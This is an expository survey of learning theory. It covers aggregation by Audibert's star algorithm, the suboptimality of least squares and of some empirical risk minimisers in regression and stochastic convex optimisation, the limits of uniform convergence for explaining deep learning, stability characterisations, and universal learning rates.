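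Juditsky and colleagues' mixture gives each candidate a weight that shrinks exponentially with its total loss so far, and averages these weights over the sample. The average excess risk of such rules is optimal, but Audibert showed that they can do badly on unlucky samples. In the coin example, with the weights that Audibert analyses, a candidate that leads by 20 labels gets 99.995% of the weight. If μ is slightly positive but the candidate −1 takes an early lead and keeps it, the rule predicts almost exactly −1, which is the wrong candidate. These samples are rare enough that the average excess risk is still of order 1/n, but they rule out a bound of order ln(1/δ)/n that holds with probability 1 − δ for every δ.

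### Audibert's star algorithm

The same paper gives a rule that also achieves the fast rate with high probability. It has two steps:

1. Find the candidate ĝ with the lowest training loss.
2. Draw a line segment from ĝ to every other candidate, and output the function with the lowest training loss on any of these segments.

The segments form a star with ĝ at its centre. Every point on a segment is a mixture of two candidates, and the identity above gives the best weight on each segment in closed form. The coin example has only two candidates, so the star is a single segment and the output is the sample mean.

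For M candidates, the excess risk is at most of order ln(M/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. To see why, let g* be the candidate with the lowest true risk, and let f̃ be the output. Let D be the distance from ĝ to g*, and E the distance from ĝ to f̃, where distance is the root mean square difference in predictions on the training points.

The star contains the midpoint between ĝ and g*. Since ĝ fits the sample at least as well as g*, the midpoint's training loss is, by the identity, at least D²/4 below that of g*. The output f̃ fits at least as well as the midpoint, so the same bound holds for f̃. The training loss is a parabola along the segment containing f̃, and f̃ is the lowest point on that segment, so the training loss of ĝ is at least E² above that of f̃. The training loss of g* is therefore also at least E² above that of f̃.

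The distance r between f̃ and g* is at most D + E, and the larger of D/2 and E is at least a third of this sum. So the training loss of f̃ is lower than that of g* by at least r²/9.

ERM has no such margin, since ĝ may fit only slightly better than g*. For the star algorithm, the noise in comparing f̃ with g* is of order r√(ln(M/δ)/n), so the excess risk is at most

C·r·√(ln(M/δ)/n) − r²/9 ≤ (9C²/4)·ln(M/δ)/n,

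leaving aside lower-order terms. The noise grows in proportion to r but the margin grows with r², as in the calculation for two candidates.

The rule has no parameter to tune, whereas the exponential weights depend on a constant that the user must set. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) compares the rule with a variant by Lecué and Mendelson, which keeps the candidates that fit nearly as well as ĝ and minimises the training loss over all their mixtures. The variant's guarantee has ln M · ln(1/δ) where the rule's guarantee has ln(M/δ). For M = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, these values are 31.8 and 11.5.

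*Hyper-sparse optimal aggregation* shows that the optimal rate requires mixing at least two candidates, which is the number the star algorithm uses. *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* (2022) extends the star algorithm's guarantee to other curved losses. The bound is inversely proportional to the curvature, so it becomes useless as the loss approaches a straight line.

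### Least squares over very rich classes

A convex class already contains every mixture of its members, so mixing can't explain a gap there. Yet least squares, which is ERM with squared loss, can still be suboptimal if the class is rich enough. Birgé and Massart (1993), in *Rates of convergence for minimum contrast estimators*, related the error of least squares to the entropy of the class, which is the logarithm of the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover the class. They obtained optimal rates when the entropy is not too large and constructed counterexamples when it is.

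Convex functions of several variables are a natural example. From here on, d is the dimension of the space, not the VC dimension. Kur, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Convex Regression in Multidimensions*, proved that for d ≥ 5, the expected squared error of least squares is of order n^(−2/d), up to logarithmic factors, while the best possible rate is n^(−4/(d+4)). The result holds for several families, including convex functions whose slope stays within a fixed bound. In eight dimensions, the rates are n^(−1/4) and n^(−1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.01 then takes 100 million examples with least squares and one million with the best estimator.

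*An Efficient Minimax Optimal Estimator For Multivariate Convex Regression* (2022) gives estimators that achieve the better rate, up to logarithmic factors, in polynomial time. But the polynomial has a high degree, and according to the paper, the estimators will probably work poorly in practice.

An estimator's error comes from variance, which is how much the fit changes from sample to sample, and bias, which is the difference between the average fit and the truth. *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Kur, Putterman and Rakhlin, 2023) proves that for convex classes, under mild assumptions, the variance of least squares never exceeds the optimal order. Any error above that order must therefore come from bias. Averaging least-squares fits from separate samples reduces only the variance, so it can't remove this excess error.

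The proof is simplest when the n input points are fixed and the noise is Gaussian. If r is chosen so that about e^(nr²) balls of radius r cover the class, the best possible error is of order r². One of these balls contains the least-squares fit with probability at least about e^(−nr²). Least squares projects the observed labels onto a convex set, so changing the noise moves the fit by at most the same distance. Gaussian noise is so concentrated that almost every outcome lies within a distance of order r of any event with at least that probability. Almost every fit therefore lies within a distance of order r of the same ball, so the variance of the fit is at most of order r².

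Chatterjee proved in 2014 that, in this fixed-point setting, no estimator beats least squares by more than a constant factor on every function in a convex class. *Some facts about the optimality of the LSE* (2024) reports that least squares is optimal for many smooth classes, but that another method outperforms it in some cases when the function must increase in each of several variables.

### Regression without noise

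In realizable regression, labels are numbers between 0 and 1, and some hypothesis in H predicts all of them exactly. Attias, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression*, showed that learning by every ERM and learning by some rule depend on different dimensions. Each dimension has a scale γ, the size of error that counts, and must be finite at every γ:

| Property of the class | Dimension that must be finite |
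|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | γ-fat-shattering |
| Every ERM learns it | γ-graph |
| Some rule learns it | γ-OIG |

The γ-graph dimension is the multiclass graph dimension, except that wherever a hypothesis departs from the reference values, it must differ from them by more than γ. The γ-OIG dimension is the largest number n of points whose one-inclusion graph has a finite part where, however the edges are directed, some labelling has more than n/3 predictions wrong by more than γ.

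A class from earlier work shows how an ERM can succeed without uniform convergence. Divide the domain into k regions, and let each hypothesis have a bit b₀, …, b_(k−1) for each region. In region j it predicts

(3/4)·bⱼ + (1/8)·(b₀ + b₁/2 + b₂/4 + …).

The first term puts the value above 3/4 or below 1/4, and all combinations of high and low values are possible. The second term encodes all the bits. With bits 1, 0, 1, the predictions are 0.90625, 0.15625 and 0.90625, and any one of them determines the whole hypothesis. So every ERM learns the class from one example, although the fat-shattering dimension is k and becomes infinite when we combine the classes for all k.

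Attias and colleagues also adapted the many-label constructions to show that some ERMs need far more data than others, and that for some classes a near-optimal learner must be improper. Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zou (2026), in *The Interplay Between Interpolation and Aggregation in Regression*, found that taking the median of the predictions of three consistent learners trained on separate samples helps, as simple combinations do in classification. The expected probability of an error above γ is then of order d_γ/n, where d_γ is the γ-graph dimension. For some classes, every proper learner needs an extra factor of ln(1/ε) in sample size.

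However, the dependence on d_γ can remain, as it does for votes with many labels. Some learnable classes have an infinite d_γ. On these classes, any rule fails if it combines finitely many hypotheses and always predicts a value between their lowest and highest predictions. On some distribution, its error exceeds γ at nearly every new point, however many examples it has.

### Learning a vector with a convex loss

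In stochastic convex optimisation, the learner picks a vector w of length at most 1 in d dimensions. Each example z has a loss f(w, z) that is convex in w and changes by no more than the distance w moves. The learner sees m independent examples from a distribution and tries to minimise the true loss F(w), the average of f(w, z) over that distribution. Let w* be a vector that minimises F.

Stochastic gradient descent starts at w₁ = 0 and uses each example once. At step t it computes the gradient gₜ of the new example's loss at wₜ, moves a distance η‖gₜ‖ in the opposite direction, and returns to the nearest permitted vector if it has left the ball. It outputs the average of w₁, …, w_m. Since ‖gₜ‖ is at most 1,

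‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, wₜ − w*⟩ + η².

Adding up over all steps gives

Σ⟨gₜ, wₜ − w*⟩ ≤ 1/(2η) + ηm/2,

which is √m for η = 1/√m. Convexity makes each inner product at least as large as the difference in loss between wₜ and w* on example t. That example played no part in choosing wₜ, so the expected difference is the true excess risk of wₜ. The output therefore has an expected excess risk of at most 1/√m, and 1/ε² examples reduce this to ε. The dimension appears nowhere in the proof.

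Regularised ERM instead minimises the training loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖². The penalty curves the objective, so replacing one training example moves the minimiser by at most 2/(λm). By this stability, the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most 2/(λm) on average. The penalty itself adds at most λ/2 to the loss of w*, so the expected excess risk is at most

λ/2 + 2/(λm),

or 2/√m when λ = 2/√m. This takes 4/ε² examples. No learner can improve on the order 1/ε², even in one dimension, because the loss may be a straight line whose slope depends on a nearly fair coin, as with the absolute loss above.

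### A bad minimiser in every sample

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2016 that some ERMs need at least order d/ε + 1/ε² examples. Burla and Livni describe a version of the construction that starts with k equally likely examples, numbered 1 to k. An error-correcting code turns each string of k signs into a codeword, a vector of length 1 in 2k dimensions. Any two codewords have an inner product below 1 − ρ/2, for some fixed ρ > 0. With k = 20, there are about a million codewords in 40 dimensions.

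The loss of w on example i is the larger of 1 − ρ/2 and the largest inner product of w with any codeword whose string has a plus in position i. This loss is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. It is flat except near those codewords, where it rises to 1.

Suppose k = 2m, so at least half of the numbers are missing from the sample. One string has a minus at every number in the sample and a plus at every other number. Its codeword has the lowest possible loss, 1 − ρ/2, on all training examples, but a loss of 1 on every number missing from the sample, so its excess risk is at least ρ/4. The zero vector is also an ERM, but its excess risk is zero. The ERM that picks this codeword works like the largest-set ERM in classification, with a separate vector for each set of unseen points.

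Here the bad ERM fails with m = d/4 examples. If the numbered examples have a total probability proportional to ε and all others have zero loss, collecting the same information takes about 1/ε times as many examples, which gives the term d/ε.

### Why every ERM needs at most d/ε + 1/ε²

Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved a matching upper bound for every ERM, up to logarithms. It also separates ERM from uniform convergence, which needs about d/ε² examples. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms:

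| Goal | Order | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with one pass, or regularised ERM | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Every ERM | d/ε + 1/ε² | 110,000 |
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 10,000,000 |

When d is at most 1/ε (100 here), the first two rows have the same order, so a badly chosen ERM matters only in higher dimensions.

The proof splits each example's loss into its tangent at w* and a remainder. The remainder is never negative, because a convex function never falls below its tangents. If w* is inside the ball, the tangents average to a constant over the distribution, so the average remainder at w equals the excess risk of w. Estimating this average is like estimating the probability of heads for a coin that rarely lands heads. Distinguishing a probability of ε from 2ε takes about 1/ε tosses, while distinguishing 1/2 from 1/2 + ε takes about 1/ε². About (1/ε)^d vectors are enough to represent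 the whole ball, so controlling the remainder at all of them takes on the order of d ln(1/ε)/ε examples.

The tangents are noisier, but they are linear, so only their average slope matters. The sample average differs from the true average by about 1/√m in any dimension, which accounts for the 1/ε² term. So the high-dimensional part of the problem behaves like realizable learning, and the noisy part doesn't depend on the dimension.

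The explicit theorem requires 3d ln(40/ε)/ε + 40/ε² examples to guarantee an excess risk of at most 40ε with probability 3/4. At d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is 2.9 million examples for an excess risk of at most 0.4, so the table shows how the numbers scale, not how many examples one would need.

### A unique minimiser that fails

In Feldman's problem, the zero vector is always a good empirical risk minimiser, so a better tie-breaking rule would solve it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already built a problem whose only minimiser fails, but it needs a dimension exponential in m. Some vectors also succeed on that problem even though their training loss exceeds the minimum by only an exponentially small amount. Feldman asked whether a dimension proportional to m is enough for the only minimiser to fail. In February 2026, Burla and Livni showed that it is, with a construction in 6m dimensions.

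The difficulty is to make the bad vector strictly better than zero on the training data. Adding a fixed linear term to each example's loss can't do this, because the bad vector depends on the whole sample and the average of such terms stays close to its true value in all directions at once. Burla and Livni instead divide w into two parts, a code part and a message part, and add three terms to Feldman's loss:

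- A linear term rewards the message part for pointing towards the examples in the sample, so at the minimum it encodes which examples the learner has seen.
- A link term takes the maximum of a linear function over all possible samples. When the message part encodes the actual sample, this maximum rewards the code part for moving towards the bad codeword for that sample.
- Small penalties on the squared lengths of both parts make the minimiser unique.

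All these terms are convex. The link term is made weak so that it changes the code part without disturbing the message. In the simplified version of the proof, which uses 6m² dimensions, the code part of the minimiser is exactly half the bad codeword. At that point, Feldman's loss is flat for every example in the sample but higher for the unseen ones, so the minimiser has constant excess risk.

Every vector whose training loss is within order m^(−3/2) of the minimum also fails. Regularised ERM succeeds because its training loss is further above the minimum, by order m^(−1/2). For m = 10,000, these differences are about 0.000001 and 0.01, ignoring constants. An open question in the paper is whether there is a problem where every vector at a given distance between these two fails.

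Gradient descent on the whole training loss can therefore overfit if it runs for too long. With m examples, the known guarantees bound its excess risk at order 1/√m when it takes T = m² steps of size η = m^(−3/2). For 10,000 examples that is 100 million steps, each using all the examples, while stochastic gradient descent has a guarantee of the same order after a single pass. In Burla and Livni's construction, gradient descent has constant excess risk once ηT reaches order m^(3/2). For smaller ηT above √m, they prove a lower bound of order √(ηT/m^(3/2)).

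These lower bounds come from worst-case problems whose losses have corners, so they don't cover smooth losses. If every example's loss curves at least as much as (λ/2)‖w‖², the expected excess risk of ERM is at most of order 1/(λm), which is no worse than 1/√m when λ is at least 1/√m. The penalty in regularised ERM adds this much curvature to any convex problem. For λ between m^(−3/2) and m^(−1/2), Burla and Livni prove that ERM's excess risk can be at least of order 1/(λm^(3/2)), which is a factor of √m below the upper bound.

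## Why can uniform convergence not close the gap?

Uniform convergence means that every hypothesis in H has a training error close to its true error. A sample large enough to guarantee this is also large enough for the worst ERM, so a proof that uses uniform convergence alone can't show that any rule needs less data than the worst ERM. The proofs that close the gap use properties of a particular rule instead. Researchers also disagree about whether uniform convergence can explain why neural networks often predict well although they are flexible enough to fit random labels. They disagree even when uniform convergence is applied only to the hypotheses that training is likely to produce.

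### From uniform convergence to the worst ERM

If training error and true error differ by at most ε/2 for every hypothesis in H, every ERM has an excess risk of at most ε. In numbers of examples, this means

best learner ≤ worst ERM at accuracy ε ≤ uniform convergence at accuracy ε/2.

The number of examples needed can rise substantially from the best learner to the worst ERM, and again from the worst ERM to uniform convergence. In the realizable case with d = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and δ, the best learner needs d/ε = 1,000 examples, the worst ERM can need (d/ε) ln(1/ε), or about 4,600, and uniform convergence needs d/ε² = 100,000. Most of the increase from 4,600 to 100,000 comes from hypotheses that no ERM would output. The training error of a hypothesis with true error 1/2 fluctuates by about 0.5/√m on m examples, so measuring it to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples.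 But 20 examples will almost certainly include one that the hypothesis gets wrong, and in the realizable case an ERM then never outputs it.

With many labels, the second quantity can be infinite while the first is small. This happens for the classes of Daniely and colleagues that only some ERMs learn, so uniform convergence fails on these classes at every sample size.

Uniform convergence ensures that the training error of the learner's output is close to its true error, which a guarantee on the learner's error alone does not. Sterkenburg calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" bound. A high training error is therefore a sign that H was a poor choice.

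### The largest error in the version space

In the realizable case, an ERM may output any hypothesis in the version space. So for every sample and every distribution,

true error of the worst ERM = largest true error in the version space.

If some hypothesis in the version space has an error above ε, some ERM outputs it, and if none has, every ERM succeeds. Any valid bound on the right-hand side therefore applies to all consistent learners and can't be lower than the error of the worst one. Refining the bound can't show that one consistent learner is better than another.

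In one example, the class contains all subsets of at most 10 out of 1,000 points, the target is the empty set, and the distribution is uniform. After 3,000 examples, the ERM rule that picks the largest consistent set still has an error of 0.01, while the rule that picks the smallest has zero error. A bound that covers the whole version space is at least 0.01 for both rules.

### Sharper bounds and larger classes

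Localised bounds are meant to avoid this by working in stages. A first bound shows that every hypothesis in the version space has true error at most some r. Uniform convergence is then applied only to hypotheses with error at most r, which gives a smaller r, and so on. In the example, these hypotheses are the sets of at most 1,000r points. As long as at least 1,000r points are unseen, one of these sets fits the sample and has error exactly r. The procedure therefore stops at r = 0.01, the largest error in the version space.

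Bounds that adapt to variance, such as the agnostic guarantee for ERM that depends on L*, are tighter for hypotheses with few errors. But for consistent hypotheses they are of order d ln(n/d)/n, so they retain the logarithmic factor. Mathiasen and colleagues note that the uniform convergence analysis of ERM gives the optimal rate when L* is a constant but not in the realizable case.

Applying uniform convergence to the class of all votes among three hypotheses from H does not close the gap, even though a vote among three consistent learners achieves the optimal rate. The VC dimension of this class is still of order d, but the class contains H, because three copies of one hypothesis also form a vote. The largest error in its version space is therefore at least as high as the largest error in the version space of H.

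In the thousand-point class it is higher. A majority vote of three sets of 10 points can label any 15 points positive, but no more, because the sets have 30 places in total and each positive point takes up at least two. After 3,000 examples, some vote therefore fits the whole sample and has an error of 0.015. Yet majority-of-three with random choices has an average error of only 0.0003 on the same amount of data.

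### Uniform bounds inside other proofs

The proof for majority-of-three combines uniform convergence with an overlap argument. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy apply the classical bound for consistent learners only inside the region where a voter is likely to err. This limits the size of that region, not the error of any hypothesis. The overlap argument then removes the logarithm.

The overlap argument needs independent voters. If all three voters were copies of one ERM's output, every uniform bound in the proof would still hold, but the vote would be no better than that ERM. So the voters' independence removes the logarithm, and that independence depends on how the rule uses its data, not on H.

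Other proofs use other properties of the learning rule. Leave-one-out proofs combine exchangeability with a small leave-one-out error, and compression proofs require that a few training examples determine the rule's output. Stability proofs use a limit on how much the output changes when one training example changes.

### Stability and learnability

Let A(S) be the output of a rule on a sample S of m examples, and let f(h, z) be the loss of hypothesis h on example z. Replace the i-th example by a fresh one, zᵢ′, and call the new sample S⁽ⁱ⁾. For A(S), zᵢ′ is a test example, while for A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) it is a training example. Swapping the two names doesn't change any expected value, so

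E[true loss − training loss] = (1/m) · Σ E[f(A(S), zᵢ′) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′)].

The left-hand side is the expected gap that uniform convergence is meant to control. The right-hand side depends on the rule and the distribution, but not on the other hypotheses in H.

This identity distinguishes the two ERMs in the thousand-point class. After 3,000 examples, the largest-set ERM mislabels a fresh point with probability 0.01, but would label it correctly if that point replaced a training example. The average change is therefore 0.01, the same as this ERM's true error. The average change for the smallest-set ERM is zero.

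Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, built a problem where uniform convergence fails completely but empirical risk minimisation still succeeds. Each example reveals a random half of the coordinates of a vector h, and the loss is the length of the revealed part plus (λ/2)‖h‖². The zero vector is the only minimiser of the training loss on every sample. With 20 examples and more than 2^20 (about a million) coordinates, there is over a 63% chance that at least one coordinate is never revealed. The unit vector along such a coordinate has a true loss 1/2 higher than its training loss.

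With infinitely many coordinates, any finite number of examples almost surely leaves some coordinate unrevealed. Localising the bound doesn't help, because the empirical and expected risks of a vector of length t in that direction differ by t/2 for every t up to 1. Yet for any loss with this much curvature, stability guarantees an expected excess risk of order 1/(λm).

Vapnik had proved that one-sided uniform convergence is necessary for ERM to succeed in a "strict" sense. This means that, whatever threshold we choose, ERM must still find the lowest loss achievable by the hypotheses that remain after we remove all those with true loss below it. He introduced this condition to exclude trivial problems in which one hypothesis beats all others on every example. The vector problem is not trivial in this way, but it fails the strict condition because, once we remove the vectors near zero, ERM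 picks a vector along an unrevealed coordinate.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then proved that stability characterises which problems are learnable. Their theorem covers any problem with a bounded loss, |f| ≤ B. A problem counts as learnable if some rule that outputs members of H has an expected excess risk that tends to zero at the same rate for all distributions. This holds if and only if some such rule has both of these properties:

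- It is stable: for every sample, every set of replacements and every test example, replacing one training example changes the loss on the test example by at most ε_stable(m), averaged over which example we replace.
- It is asymptotically an ERM: for every distribution, its expected training loss is within ε_erm(m) of the lowest possible.

Both quantities must tend to zero as m grows.

One direction has a short proof. The expected training loss of the output is at most ε_erm above the best true loss in H. By the swapping identity, its expected true loss is at most ε_stable above its expected training loss. The expected excess risk is therefore at most ε_stable + ε_erm.

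For the other direction, we can run any successful rule on only √m of the m examples. Replacing an unused example changes nothing, so the average change is at most 2B/√m. The unused examples also act as test data, which keeps training loss close to true loss.

The stable rule's training loss is nearly minimal. A successful rule works on every distribution, including one that draws examples at random from the sample itself, so from a small part of the sample it nearly minimises the loss on the whole sample. The same output is also nearly optimal for the true distribution, so the lowest training loss must be close to the best true loss. The stable rule's training loss is therefore close to both.

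The theorem gives little information about sample complexity, because this conversion weakens the guarantee so much. Suppose B = 1 and a rule has an expected excess risk of 1/√m, which is 0.0001 with 100 million examples. For the stable rule, the theorem guarantees only a training loss within 3m^(−1/8) + 8/√m of the minimum, which is about 0.3 with the same number of examples.

A rule can succeed without being stable or close to an ERM. In one of the paper's examples, a rule outputs the sample as a set, and the loss is 1 for each example inside the set. For a continuous distribution, the training loss is as high as possible, but the true loss is zero. The theorem also leaves out improper rules, so it doesn't cover the problems with many labels that only improper rules can learn.

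### Covering only what the algorithm outputs

We can still try to apply uniform convergence only to the hypotheses that a particular rule can output, and this works for the smallest-set ERM. If the target is a set of 10 points, the rule can output only its 1,024 subsets. The bound for finite classes then gives (ln 1,024 + ln(1/δ))/ε, or 1,154 examples at ε = δ = 0.01, with no factor of ln(1/ε). We can run the rule without knowing the target, since only the proof uses it.

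Many researchers took a similar approach to neural networks, considering only networks whose weights have small norms. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested several of the resulting bounds on networks with five layers of 1,024 units, trained on images of handwritten digits. With m training examples, the test error fell like m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, because the norms grew with the amount of data. At these rates, 16 times as much data reduces the test error by a factor of 3.3 and raises the bounds by a factor of 6.6. The bounds behaved better when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

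They then asked whether a better choice of class could help, and considered the smallest class that could give a guarantee. They allowed any collection of samples with total probability at most δ to be discarded, and kept only the classifiers that the algorithm outputs on the remaining samples. Uniform convergence then requires each of these classifiers to have nearly the same error on every remaining sample as on the true distribution.

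In the main example, each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y is the label, 1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, with m the number of training examples. The second is noise in D dimensions, with a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier's weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step per example. After training, the weights on the first part are 2mu, and the weights on the second part are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

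The classifier is right when its output times y is positive. For m = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, this product is approximately:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, with a standard deviation of 1 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier is right on all the training examples and wrong on only about 0.004% of new ones. But if we reverse the noise in every training example, the same classifier gets the entire sample wrong. Noise and reversed noise have the same distribution, so the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original.

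The troublesome samples therefore cannot all be discarded. If δ is at most 1/4, a random sample and its reversed version both remain with probability at least 1/2. The classifier trained on the random sample has an error close to 0 on the true distribution but an error of 1 on the reversed sample. The theorem applies when D is at least of order m ln(m/δ) and m ln(1/ε). With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's true error then exceeds its training error by at most ε, but even the best uniform bound on this gap is at least 1 − ε.

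Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The two classes were spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As the number of training examples m grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly like 1/√m. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives an equally likely sample. The network misclassified all of the moved points. When the outer sphere had a radius of 2 instead, the network classified both the test points and the moved points correctly, so the argument no longer applied.

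This failure is the opposite of the one in the version space, where some hypotheses have a low training error but a high true error. Here all the classifiers have a low true error, and some have a high error on samples they weren't trained on. A one-sided bound, which limits only how far true error exceeds training error, would be tiny for these classifiers. But to get this bound this way, we would need to know in advance that they all have a low true error.

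According to Nagarajan and Kolter, existing techniques prove two-sided bounds. They show that this is also true of a common use of PAC-Bayesian bounds, which starts by bounding the average error of randomly perturbed networks. In the linear example, the resulting bound for a single classifier is still at least about 0.22. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats the caveat that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

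None of this contradicts the fundamental theorem. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still reaches the classical conclusion that a learner needs a simple class to have a probabilistic guarantee of a small gap between training and true error. In that theory, the guarantee covers every distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

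### Uniform convergence for a substitute

In the main reply, *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) accept that uniform convergence fails for the trained classifier and apply it to a substitute classifier. They split the gap between the trained classifier's true and training error into three parts: the difference in true error between the two classifiers, the substitute's gap between true and training error, and the difference in training error between the two classifiers. Uniform convergence only has to control the substitute's gap.

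One of their examples uses points with an even number of binary features. The learning rule returns a classifier that mislabels only the exact opposite of each training point, with every feature flipped, unless that opposite is also in the sample. With 40 features and 1,000 examples, the classifier's true error is below one in a billion. But the sample made by flipping every training point is as likely to be drawn as the original, and the classifier mislabels every point in it unless the original contains two opposite points. The expected uniform gap is therefore above 0.999999.

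The substitute discards the first k features of every training point and averages the classifier's predictions over random values of those features. This leaves the expected true error unchanged, but the substitute makes few errors on the opposite sample. The bound on the classifier's gap is 0.7% for k = 20 and 0.0005% for k = 30. For k = 40, the substitute no longer depends on the data, and the argument becomes circular because it bounds the classifier's expected error by that same error.

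Negrea and colleagues also studied linear regression with more features than examples and noisy labels, where the rule outputs the shortest weight vector that fits every label exactly. Under a condition on the features that Bartlett and co-authors had found, the rule's expected squared error tends to the noise variance σ², the best possible value. But no class that contains the output with probability above 2/3 has an expected uniform gap that stays at or below 1.5σ². The substitute here is the vector that the same rule would output if the labels had no noise, and it satisfies uniform convergence under Bartlett's condition. In the first version of the paper, Negrea and colleagues claimed this under a weaker condition, but they withdrew that claim after Alexander Tsigler pointed out an error.

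Others restricted uniform convergence to predictors that fit the sample exactly. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) argued that for a similar regression problem, two-sided bounds can't show that the error tends to the optimum, but a bound on the largest true error among short interpolating vectors can. With Koehler, they proved such a bound for Gaussian data in 2021 and recovered the result of Bartlett and co-authors. The quantity they bound is again the largest error in a version space, now restricted to vectors of limited length. It is small because every interpolating vector of nearly minimal length predicts well.

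These positive results concern linear regression and artificial classifiers, so they don't settle the question for trained networks. Stability doesn't settle it yet either. According to *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026), classical stability bounds can also be vacuous for models that fit their training data exactly. The paper argues that no single classical mechanism should be expected to explain every case, and calls for a theorem to separate the cases where stability explains good predictions from those where it can't.

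## Is the gap still there for a fixed distribution and for trained networks?

If we fix the distribution and let the sample grow, the gap between ERM and the best rule disappears for some classes and widens for others. In the realizable case, a badly chosen ERM rule can have an error of order (log n)/n after n examples, while the best rule's error is of order 1/n. On some classes, the error of a badly chosen ERM rule falls arbitrarily slowly while the best rule's error falls exponentially. Neural networks can also fit their training data perfectly and predict badly, but in the main experiment on this, the researchers had to steer training towards such networks.

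### Fixing the distribution first

Sample complexity allows a different worst distribution for each sample size. Suppose each hypothesis labels one natural number 1 and all others 0, and a learner labels every number 0 until it sees a positive example. If the target's positive number has probability p, the expected error after n examples is p(1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, this is 0.00037 after 1,000 examples and 0.000000045 after 10,000. The error falls exponentially for every fixed p, but if p is set to 1/n for each n, the error is about 0.37/n. The worst-case rate is therefore 1/n, although no single distribution gives that learning curve.

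*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) studies how fast error falls on each fixed distribution as the sample size n grows. A class H is universally learnable at rate R if one learner has expected error at most C·R(cn) on every realizable distribution, where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution. "Realizable" here only requires H to contain hypotheses with error arbitrarily close to zero. Every class with at least three hypotheses has one of three optimal rates: e^(−n), 1/n or arbitrarily slow. In the last case, some learner's error still tends to zero on every realizable distribution, but no single rate holds for all of them.

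We can find the rate of a class from a game in which an adversary shows points one at a time and reveals each label after the learner has guessed it. The labels must always fit some hypothesis in H. For thresholds on the real line, which label a point 1 if it is at least some t, the adversary can force mistakes forever by showing points inside the interval where t may still lie and declaring each guess wrong. The optimal rate is then 1/n. For thresholds on the natural numbers, a learner can guess 0 until it sees a 1, after which only finitely many thresholds remain. It makes finitely many mistakes on any sequence, and the optimal rate is e^(−n). A learner can achieve this rate by running such a strategy on several batches of data and combining the results.

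A harder game separates classes that can be learned at rate 1/n from those that require arbitrarily slow rates. In round k, the adversary shows k points at once, and the learner tries to name a labelling of them that will turn out to be wrong. If the adversary can keep every labelling possible forever, the class requires arbitrarily slow rates. Otherwise, the learner eventually rules out one labelling of every set of some size k. The remaining labellings behave like a class of VC dimension below k, which the one-inclusion graph algorithm learns at rate 1/n.

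### The four rates of ERM

Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, found four possible rates for the worst ERM in the realizable case. The rate is e^(−n) if H is finite and arbitrarily slow if its VC dimension is infinite. For all other classes, it is either 1/n or (log n)/n.

| Class | Best rule | Worst ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite class with at least three hypotheses | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
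| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | 1/n |
| Thresholds on the natural numbers | e^(−n) | 1/n |
| Half-planes | 1/n | (log n)/n |
| Single points on the natural numbers | e^(−n) | (log n)/n |
| At least half of one block (explained below) | e^(−n) | arbitrarily slow |

For thresholds on the natural numbers, let the number t have probability 2^(−t), and let every label be 0. The worst ERM places its threshold just after the largest number in the sample, which gives an average error of about 0.72/n. A better rule places its threshold at the smallest number labelled 1 in the sample, or labels everything 0 if there is none. It can err only if the sample missed one particular number, so its error falls exponentially on every distribution. If we add the function that is 0 everywhere to the class, this rule is also an ERM, and the difference between the exponential rate and 1/n comes only from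 how ties are broken.

The logarithmic factor can also remain when the distribution is fixed. Suppose the natural numbers are arranged in blocks, where block k holds 2^k numbers, each with probability 4^(−k), and every label is 0. If the hypotheses are single points, the worst ERM picks the most probable number it has not seen. After k·4^k·ln 2 examples, about one number in block k is still unseen. The average error is then about 5/n for k = 10, when n is 7.3 million, and 10/n for k = 20, when n is 15 trillion. Each block is in effect a larger coupon collector's problem than the last, so the error multiplied by n grows without limit, in proportion to log n.

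The best rule for single points has an exponential rate. Hanneke and Xu build a class whose best rate is exactly 1/n by using the natural numbers and the real line as two separate parts of one domain. Each hypothesis either labels a single natural number 1 or is a threshold on the line, and it is 0 on the other part. The thresholds prevent any rate faster than 1/n. The combined class has VC dimension 1, so the one-inclusion graph algorithm has an expected error of at most 1/(n + 1). The worst ERM still has rate (log n)/n because of the single points. For half-planes, the worst ERM also has rate (log n)/n, and the best rate is also 1/n, which the support vector machine achieves.

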